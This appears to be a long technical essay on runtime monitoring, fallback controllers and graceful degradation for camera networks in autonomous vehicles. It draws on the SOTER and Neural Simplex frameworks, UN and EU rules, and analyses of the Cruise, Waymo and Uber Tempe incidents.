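Background testing gives direct evidence about the component. While the camera network is switched off, it keeps running and the monitor compares its object list with the lidar's, but the planner doesn't use its output. The number of objects compared matters more than the time. On an empty road the two lists agree because both are empty, and a parked car seen in 30 successive frames is only one test. If the network finds 300 independent objects without missing any, the designers can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, because a network that missed exactly 1 in 100 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding them all. In light traffic, encountering 300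 independent objects may take longer than the journey.

### SOTER: return from a safer place

The classic Simplex proof covers the switch to the fallback. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, extends the proof to the switch back.

The programmer defines a set of safe states and, inside it, a smaller set of "safer" states. The decision module runs every Δ seconds. It switches to the fallback by the usual Simplex rule, but checks 2Δ ahead so that the fallback runs at least once before the robot could leave the safe set. If the fallback is in control, the module switches back as soon as the robot is in the safer set.

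The proof that the robot stays safe requires that the fallback can keep it in the safe set indefinitely, and that no command can take it out of the safe set within 2Δ if it starts in the safer set. The second condition also prevents an immediate switch back to the fallback. A third condition requires the fallback always to bring the robot into the safer set eventually, which ensures that the learned controller regains control.

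The gap between the thresholds for switching a component off and restoring it can be wide or narrow. In Desai and colleagues' drone, the fallback lands the drone when the remaining charge might otherwise become too low for a landing, and the learned component regains control only when the charge is above 85 per cent. For obstacles, they used the same boundary for both switches. They warn that a narrow gap may cause more switching, and they leave the choice to the programmer. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which describes a later version, also lets the programmer make the module look further ahead, which keeps the drone further from walls. When several monitors trip at once, a fixed order of priority determines which fallback runs, with collision avoidance first.

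In the original experiments, the drone flew a short course in 10 seconds with the unverified controller alone, 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 seconds with the fallback alone. With the unverified controller alone, it could hit obstacles. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the unverified controllers flew the drone more than 96 per cent of the time, and the fallback prevented a possible failure 109 times. The drone crashed 34 times, each time because the computer did not run the fallback soon enough after the decision module switched to it. If those 34 cases are separate from the 109, about a quarter of the switches came too late. The team expects a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes, but did not test one.

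SOTER returns control to a component when the robot is in a safe place, without checking whether the component has recovered. This is acceptable for a faulty controller, because the decision module can step in again, but not for a faulty camera network that supplies the distances the module uses. SOTER assumes that the drone's position data are trustworthy and that all obstacles are stationary and known in advance. A camera network on a street has to pass a test of its output before it is switched back on.

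### Neural Simplex: retraining while switched off

A network that returns to control unchanged may repeat its mistake. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the network while the fallback is in control.

The network continues to propose commands, but the system doesn't carry them out. At each step, software simulates what the proposed command would have done. If the command would have taken the system out of the recoverable set, the network gets a large penalty. Otherwise, it gets a score for performance. The training software uses these penalties and scores to adjust the network.

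Phan and colleagues found that this penalty was essential. In a test with a simulated pendulum, they trained some networks by only replacing each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command, and those networks still output unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs. Networks trained with the penalty never did. A network trained only on good commands presumably cannot learn which ones to avoid.

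The team used two rules for returning control to the network. The first simulates the retrained network for a number of steps and restores it if it would not trip the switch again. This is less cautious than SOTER's rule, which accounts for every possible command, but safety doesn't depend on it because the decision module is still monitoring. The second rule requires a set distance from the switching boundary. When a simulated rover is travelling at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

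The rover drove to a target from 10,000 random starting points, and the fallback had to take over in 456 of these runs. That gave the network about 71,000 retraining steps. The team then tested it without the fallback on 1,000 new runs:

| Retraining steps | Unrecoverable command | Out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
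| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 steps of retraining helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because retraining concentrates on situations in which the network fails. During retraining, the rover ran out of time more often at first and less often later, so a network restored halfway through would have been safer but sometimes slower.

In a simulated artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's insulin, the team started with a deliberately undertrained network. The fallback, which turns off the insulin pump, took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) combined Neural Simplex with another switching method on a simulated local power grid. Retraining again prevented repeat violations.

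The conditions in these tests favoured retraining. The controllers had the full state of the system, the simulator could compute the result of every command, and the rover's obstacles stayed in the same places in training and testing. A camera network that has missed a pedestrian needs the correct answer before it can learn from the mistake. The lidar could supply an answer while the network is off, but a network trained on the lidar's output would also learn the lidar's errors. The two would then agree more often when both are wrong, and the monitor that compares them would miss more faults.

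## Should the machine stop, slow down or carry on?

While a camera network is switched off for testing or retraining, the vehicle still has to stop, slow down or carry on. The simplest rule is to stop everything. It comes from factories, where a welding arm is bolted to the floor behind a fence. When someone cuts the arm's power, spring-loaded brakes clamp its joints, and it can stay that way for a week without hurting anyone.

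An aircraft cannot safely shut down in flight. A small drone falls if its motors stop. An aeroplane can glide for a while without engines, but its only stable state is on the ground, and it needs working controls to land.

A car can stop anywhere, but other drivers have to avoid it. Suppose a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway, and a bend hides it from the next driver until he is 100 metres away. He is travelling at 30 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. He needs 135 metres to stop, so he hits the car at almost 19 metres per second (67 kilometres an hour). If the car had slowed to 15 metres per second and kept going, he would have closed the gap by only 45 metres before matching its speed.

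### Deciding what to give up

Slowing down is a form of *graceful degradation*, the loss of function in planned steps, in proportion to what has failed. Planning the steps means deciding in advance what the system will still guarantee after each fault. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, gave a formal method for this, the *relaxation lattice*. Designers list the constraints that the system relies on and write a specification for each set of constraints that might still hold. The more constraints hold, the stricter the specification. If C and D are two such sets, then

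C ⊆ D implies Allowed(D) ⊆ Allowed(C)

where Allowed(C) is the set of behaviours that the specification permits when only the constraints in C hold.

For example, a queue of jobs ranked by urgency may be copied across several computers so that it survives a crash. Normally the system hands out the most urgent job first, and hands out each job only once. To do so, it has to reach enough computers to find every job that has been added, and enough to check which jobs have been taken. If crashes prevent it from finding every added job, it may hand out jobs in the wrong order. If they prevent it from checking which jobs have been taken, it may hand out a job twice. Sending two taxis to one passenger is a nuisance, but giving a patient the same dose twice could kill her, so which constraint to give up depends on the application.

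When sensors fail in the example vehicle, only the requirements about the trip can be relaxed. With every sensor working, the vehicle must reach its destination on time. With fewer, it may arrive late, or may only have to stop somewhere suitable. Every specification, including the weakest, must still require it to avoid collisions.

### Putting a number on what is left

The lattice puts specifications in order but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. *A Framework for Scalable Analysis and Design of System-wide Graceful Degradation* (2003) adds a score, called utility, for how useful the system still is with a given combination of working components. By the paper's definition, a system degrades gracefully if its utility falls in proportion to component failures.

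Ten components, each either working or not, have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to score by hand. Designers can group the components into subsystems and score each group separately. Two groups of five have 32 combinations each, so designers score 64 combinations and add a rule for combining the two results. The scores describe what the system can do after a failure but not how likely the failure is, so designers still have to look separately for causes that could make several components fail together.

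A system can sometimes replace a lost function with one it already has for another purpose. Shelton and Koopman call this *alternative functionality* and tested it on a simulated elevator in 2004. The modified design tolerated many combinations of failures that had stopped the original. For example, an elevator with broken buttons could stop at every floor in turn. The example vehicle can similarly use its lidar to help it stay in its lane without a camera, because lidar measures how strongly a surface reflects and painted lines reflect more than tarmac. However, the lidar cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one.

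### Degraded modes for the example vehicle

These considerations lead to a table that the designers can write before the vehicle ever drives. The speeds are illustrative:

| Lost | Permitted speed | Permitted manoeuvres | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 m/s | All | Destination |
| Camera | 7 m/s | Keep lane and turn; no overtaking, no junctions with traffic lights | Destination if the route allows, otherwise the nearest parking space |
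| Lidar | 3 m/s | Keep lane and pull over | The first clear place at the kerb |
| Camera and lidar | Brake to 0 | Brake; steer only along a path checked before the loss | Stopped at the kerb if that path leads there, otherwise in the lane |

The 7 metres per second in the second row comes from the stopping distance, assuming that the lidar reliably detects a low obstacle 10 metres away. At that speed, the vehicle takes 1.7 seconds and 7 metres to stop, including the check interval and brake delay. A pedestrian walking towards it covers 2.55 metres in that time, which brings the total to 9.55 metres, just inside the lidar's range.

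No such calculation supports the third row. Without lidar, the vehicle relies on a camera network that nobody has verified, and the radar alone can't settle a disagreement with it. Driving at 3 metres per second therefore limits the harm from a collision that the vehicle may fail to prevent. At that speed, the vehicle has 9 per cent of the kinetic energy it has at 10 metres per second.

In the last row, the vehicle relies on information from before the sensors failed, which quickly goes out of date. Braking from 10 metres per second takes 2 seconds, and a pedestrian can walk 3 metres in that time. A longer manoeuvre to reach a better parking place would use even older information.

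Scoring the rows shows designers where the vehicle degrades badly. If the full trip is worth 1, the second row might be worth 0.6, the third 0.1 and the last 0. Losing one of the three sensors then lowers the score by 0.4 in the second row and by 0.9 in the third. A second lidar would improve the third row most. The scores should only compare modes that are already safe, because a vehicle that ignored the loss of its lidar and drove on at full speed would earn the highest score.

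### The minimal risk condition

The end states in the last two rows are examples of a *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip. Despite the name, this state doesn't necessarily carry the lowest possible risk. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defined it in January as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". The June version describes a stable, stopped condition that a driver or automated system brings about "to reduce the risk of a crash". The reasons for doing so include a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and a human driver who doesn't respond to a request to take over.

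To reach this condition, the vehicle must first work out which stopping places it can still get to with its working sensors and brakes. It picks the best one, plans a path, signals, slows down and stops. It then applies the parking brake, switches on its hazard lights and calls for help.

A vehicle that has lost its perception may be unable to reach the safest stopping places, because it usually has to see more on the way to them. From 30 metres per second, an ordinary stop in the lane takes 6 seconds and 90 metres, and the vehicle needs to know little beyond what is in front of it. To reach the hard shoulder, it also has to check the lanes it crosses and check that nobody is standing on the shoulder. Reaching an exit 2 kilometres away at 15 metres per second takes more than two minutes, and perception has to work throughout.

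### What the UN rules require

In June 2026 a United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global ones. Both have the same technical content. One is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals.

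Regulation 185 was still a draft in early October 2026. A formal notice dated 30 July gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The draft fails if more than one-fifth of the 62 members object, which would take 13. This seems unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June and all of those voted in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A UN official told the news agency AFP that he expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China are not members of the agreement. The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 (European Commission, 2022).

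GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that defines "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" broadly, as any failure in the system's ability to drive within its intended conditions. The definition includes warning signals from other systems, faults that a human driver would notice without a warning signal, and faults in the driving system itself. A camera network that misses pedestrians seems to fall into the last group.

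The UN calls the stopped state a *mitigated risk condition*. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the draft's tables. Some systems depend on a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that if this person doesn't respond, the vehicle has to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

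The rules do not prescribe a single end state. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance calls for a full stop with the parking brake on. Possible examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineers' standards body SAE, proposes clarifying that when a vehicle leaves its intended conditions, the system must aim for a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user.

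This flexibility suits vehicles with very different sensors, but it makes the regulation harder to check. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on safety management, the safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and reports from vehicles in service, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. Manufacturers have to report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition, but SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the text doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches it in an unsafe place or when conflicts arise on the way. The regulation also doesn't define an unsafe stopping place.

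### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped after a collision in San Francisco and then caused harm by trying to move to a better stopping place. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators.

A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Until then, the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to Exponent's findings in IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software then classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, so it moved towards the outermost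 lane and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that led to the second movement. The system failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and about the car's own position. Exponent found that her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them as a person. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car could have driven as far as 100 feet (30 metres). It stopped sooner because the software detected an imbalance between the wheels.

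This could happen without any sensor failing. The rule to pull over after a side impact was reasonable, since a car with a scraped door shouldn't block a lane, but the software applied it to the wrong kind of collision. Pulling over safely required the car to confirm that nobody was underneath it or in its way, while staying put would have needed almost no perception.

The rule for false trips applies here too. Suppose that blocking a lane does 10 units of harm and moving with a person under the car does 10,000. The car should stay where it is if the probability that someone is underneath exceeds 10/10,010, or about 0.1 per cent. The evidence supported a far higher probability. The software had been tracking a pedestrian close to the car, the car had hit something, and the pedestrian had disappeared from the list. A check on consistency over time could have kept the car stationary until someone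 had located her.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because of a defect in their "Collision Detection Subsystem". According to the recall filing, the software could make a car pull over when it should stay put, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The remedy was a software update to keep the car stationary in such cases. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is too rare for a test fleet to encounter reliably, so the designers would have had to find the flaw by analysing the pull-over manoeuvre the car used as a fallback.

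Both reports came from firms that Cruise was paying. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, points out in Smith (2024) that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent's published report also has redactions. The report's main technical findings are still credible because they count against Cruise. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

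In an analysis of the crash, Philip Koopman (2024), who also worked on the elevator, argues that heading for a minimal risk condition is not an adequate strategy in complicated situations, and that overly aggressive automation after the collision made matters worse. The car's final position supports his first point, because the car was stable and stopped, as the BSI definition requires, but a woman was trapped underneath it.

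After the crash, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise's statement, the department said, among other things, that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### When the whole fleet stops

A rule that a stationary car should stay put has a different weakness, which appears only when many cars follow it at once. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, some with their hazard lights on, and other drivers had to drive around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

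The cars' sensors were working. Waymo later explained that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car sometimes requests confirmation from the company's remote staff before going. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The power cut caused a surge of requests, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

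Suppose a fleet has 500 cars and 25 people on duty to answer their requests for help. Each request takes 30 seconds, so the staff can answer 50 a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, at scattered times, about eight arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If all 500 cars send requests at once, the last one waits ten minutes. Requesting help is cautious behavior for each car, and testing a single car would not reveal the delay.

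Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and that it would improve its emergency procedures and its work with the emergency services. The first measure tackles the cause of the queue, but it also means more cars cross relying on their software alone. If the software makes a mistake at a dark junction, the result could be a collision instead of a delay. The information must also reach the cars during a power cut, when mobile networks may be overloaded or losing power.

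A fault inside the company can also stop many cars at once. In June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages that *Wired* reported the following month. The fix for dark traffic lights would not have helped, because the cars all depended on one server. Designers can address that fault by letting each car finish its trip or reach a parking place without the connection.

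There should therefore be a degraded-mode table for the fleet as well as for each vehicle. It should consider whether a car would stop at the kerb or in a junction, and whether another car has already stopped in the next lane, because a fire engine can pass one stopped car on a two-lane street but not two side by side. The operator can also stop sending cars into an affected district before those already there need help.

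Tests of a single vehicle can't reveal a disruption that takes a hundred vehicles to create. The UN draft relies on reports from vehicles in service, which could reveal one. But a robotaxi that stops in the middle of a junction with its parking brake on may count as having reached its mitigated risk condition. On SAE's reading, the manufacturer would not have to report that stop as a failure to reach the condition.

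## Who should be able to operate the switch?

During the San Francisco power cut, the robotaxis' software stopped the cars at dark junctions, and some could leave only after remote staff had answered a request. Stopping and restarting a machine can be the job of different people, or of nobody. There are four candidates: an automatic monitor, a person in or beside the vehicle, a remote operator, and a developer who can disable a feature in every vehicle at once. The times in this comparison are rough:

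| Operator | Time to act | Information available | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor | 0.1 to 0.5 seconds | Sensor data and the network's output | Trips on a harmless oddity, or misses a fault it has no test for |
| Person on the spot | 1 to 20 seconds | The whole scene, but little about the state of the software | Is looking elsewhere |
| Remote operator | Seconds to minutes | Delayed pictures from the vehicle's own cameras | Misjudges the scene, or answers late because many vehicles are calling |
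| Developer | Minutes to months | Records from the whole fleet, but no view of the street | Acts after the harm, or disables a working part in thousands of vehicles |

The example vehicle has one second before it must brake for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, and only the automatic monitor can reliably operate the switch in that time.

### How long a driver needs

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down. In one large analysis they cite, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per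 second covers about 82 metres in that time.

Most drivers respond faster than the average, and a few are much slower. Suppose five drivers need 1.5, 1.8, 2, 2.3 and 6 seconds to respond. Their mean is 2.72 seconds, and a car that allows exactly that long gives four of them enough time. The fifth responds more than 3 seconds too late, and at motorway speed the car travels almost 100 metres during that delay.

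A longer warning helps only up to a point. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. This time is hard to predict. In one study they cite, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. That study found no significant difference with age, but another found that older drivers were slower.

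Simulator studies may also overstate how ready drivers are, because participants have more reason to expect a request to take over than a driver who has watched a car behave perfectly for an hour. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request came between 30 and 60 seconds after automated driving began. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave its 37 participants 4, 8 or 12 seconds and showed them a countdown.

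In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads from 364 drivers whose assistance systems required constant supervision. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another car. Where drivers braked or steered, 65.6 per cent had begun before the system disengaged, so they had noticed the problem themselves.

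In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system disengaged. For these, the team calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A gap of 20 metres closing at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

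This means that a car is often not yet in a safe state when its driver takes control, so automatic emergency braking should stay on during the handover. It doesn't prove that the handover made matters worse, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, whoever applies them, and nobody knows what the assistance system would have done.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last six seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

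| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 20 m/s | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
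| 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected the woman in good time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect such pedestrians.

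Uber added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. It then waited a second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator when the wait began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

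The car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19.3 metres per second when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 8 metres per second, compared with the actual 17.4. The achievable speed would have been somewhere above 8 because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up. Under the rule for weighing false trips, Uber's design gave much weight to avoiding needless braking and almost none to making a collision less severe.

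The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so 17 is probably too high. A British research centre, Thatcham Research, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided it or slowed considerably before hitting it.

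That left the operator, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone and spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

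The operator's inattention was foreseeable. People are poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera facing the driver's seat. A design that relies on a person as its fallback has to monitor that person as well as the network.

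Uber later added such a check, a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also brought back the second operator, phased out the delay and let the car brake hard to soften a collision. It changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which suggests that at least one of the original objections could be solved with fairly ordinary engineering.

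### Help from a distance

Like a passenger, a remote operator may struggle to notice a fault in time, and the network adds a delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* states that the company's remote staff neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. They answer requests from the car, whose software can reject the advice. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad, so sending a picture and receiving an answer takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The example vehicle travels 3 to 5 metres in that time, not counting the time the operator needs to understand the picture.

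A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds was enough to reduce driving performance. Such a delay matters most when someone is steering remotely. Remote staff are suited to jobs like deciding whether a stationary car may pass a parked lorry, where the delay matters little.

The number of remote helpers is a tighter constraint. Waymo has about 70 on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars. If every car requested help at once and each request took 30 seconds to handle, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. None of the seven companies that answered the senator disclosed how often its staff have to help, so outsiders can't calculate the normal workload.

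Remote operators also rely on the vehicle's own sensors, so mud on the camera blocks their view too. If the connection fails, they can't intervene at all. In either case, someone at the scene may have to act. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way during the response to a 2026 shooting in Austin.

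People also disagree about who is legally in charge while a remote operator is helping. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a car that requests help could count as a driver-assistance system for those few tens of seconds, with the remote operator as its driver. Waymo emphasizes that the operator gives advice, which suggests that the operator is not the driver. If the software really can reject a bad answer, the operator has less control than a driver, but the safety of the decision then depends on the same software that requested help.

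### The red button

Factories have long used emergency stops. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for them, a person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, at any time and in any operating mode, and it must override the machine's other functions without disabling its other protections. The control is red, on a yellow background where practicable. Once it is pressed, the machine must stay stopped until a person resets the control by hand at the same place, and the reset must only permit a restart, not cause one.

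Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes an emergency stop as only a "complementary protective measure", a backup for the guards and interlocks that should prevent the danger. Operators of Uber's car in Tempe could disengage the automated system with a red knob or by braking or steering, but the knob could not replace working emergency braking.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A drone in flight seems to qualify if stopping means cutting power to its motors.

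A separate standard, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories. The definitions are also in Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, which takes them from the equivalent American standard:

| Category | What happens | On the example vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators (motors and other moving parts) goes off at once | It coasts, unless its brakes engage when power fails |
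| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | It brakes and steers to a stop, then shuts down |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | It brakes to a stop and waits, ready to drive on |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, and designers choose between them by assessing the risk. For a welding arm with spring-loaded brakes, category 0 is often best because it doesn't depend on any software. On the example vehicle, category 0 could be disastrous. From 10 metres per second, the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop with its brakes. Without them it rolls 250 metres, possibly without powered steering, assuming friction and air resistance slow it by 0.2 metres per second squared.

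Category 1 therefore suits the vehicle, but it relies on the controller to carry out the stop, and a faulty controller may never finish it. The vehicle needs about 2 seconds to brake from 10 metres per second, so a separate timer might cut the motor's power after 3 seconds, whatever the controller is doing, and let spring-loaded brakes hold the wheels.

The categories describe actuators, and a perception component has none. Switching it off means that the planner stops using its output, which can happen immediately. Cutting its power as well would usually be a mistake, because the network has to keep running for the background tests that determine whether it can return. Smoke from the camera's computer would be a good reason to cut the power anyway. Otherwise, it is best to isolate a faulty camera network's output at once, keep the network powered and let the vehicle slow down or make a controlled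 stop.

Robot makers already distinguish stops triggered by a person from automatic ones. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a section of a manual for ABB's industrial robots, describes separate inputs for the two, either of which can trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop. A protective stop typically comes from a sensor, such as a light beam that someone has walked through. A runtime monitor does the same job for a camera network. With separate inputs, the emergency button still works when the monitor has failed.

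### Feature flags and circuit breakers

Developers have their own switches, such as the *feature flag*, a setting that software reads to decide whether to use a particular function. If the example vehicle's camera network has a flag, its developer can turn the network off across the fleet without sending out new software.

The flag takes effect only when a vehicle reads it. If vehicles check a server once a minute, one travelling at 10 metres per second may drive 600 metres before it reads a change, and one in an underground garage may not read it until it leaves. A change of flag should also start the planned switch to the fallback, because removing the vision network while the vehicle is overtaking could cause the accident the developer wanted to prevent. The vehicle also needs a rule for when it can't read the flag. Keeping the last known value is usually sensible, provided a restart doesn't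 erase it.

When the developer operates the switch, its decision is often the slowest step. Cruise recalled its cars to correct their pull-over software only the month after one of them dragged a pedestrian. But a developer can compare records from thousands of vehicles and find faults that individual passengers may never notice, such as a network that misses one obstacle in 10,000. A fleet-wide change can also weaken a safeguard in every vehicle at once, as Tesla may have done when it removed the chime from its driver alert.

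A *circuit breaker*, in software, is an automatic switch placed between a component and the programs that use it. It has three states:

- **Closed.** Requests reach the component, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open.** After too many failures, the breaker blocks requests and returns a fallback answer at once.
- **Half-open.** After a waiting period, it lets a few requests through. If they succeed, it closes again. If they fail, it reopens.

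Web services use circuit breakers to stop one slow component from tying up all the others. These breakers normally count error messages and late replies, so, like a watchdog, they miss wrong answers that arrive on time. On a vehicle, the breaker also has to count the runtime monitor's alarms. In its half-open state, a web breaker sends a component a few real customer requests to test whether it has recovered. A website can risk those requests failing, but a vehicle should test the network in the background instead.

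### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system's design must also help them understand its limits and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, so a provider may choose another. It also requires protection against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves.

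These duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly to robotaxis, because the Act leaves cars mainly to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Those rules are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when they change.

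Article 14's requirement of a "safe state" matters more than the button. A button that cut power to a moving machine might well fail the requirement, while a slower procedure that parks the machine could meet it. The Tempe crash also suggests why the article asks for more than a button, since a person who isn't watching won't press one.

### The switch as a target

Anyone who can trigger a safety switch can disable the machine. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis, and the cars stayed put until someone removed the cones. The cars were programmed to stop when their sensors received this kind of input, so the protesters didn't need to break into any software.

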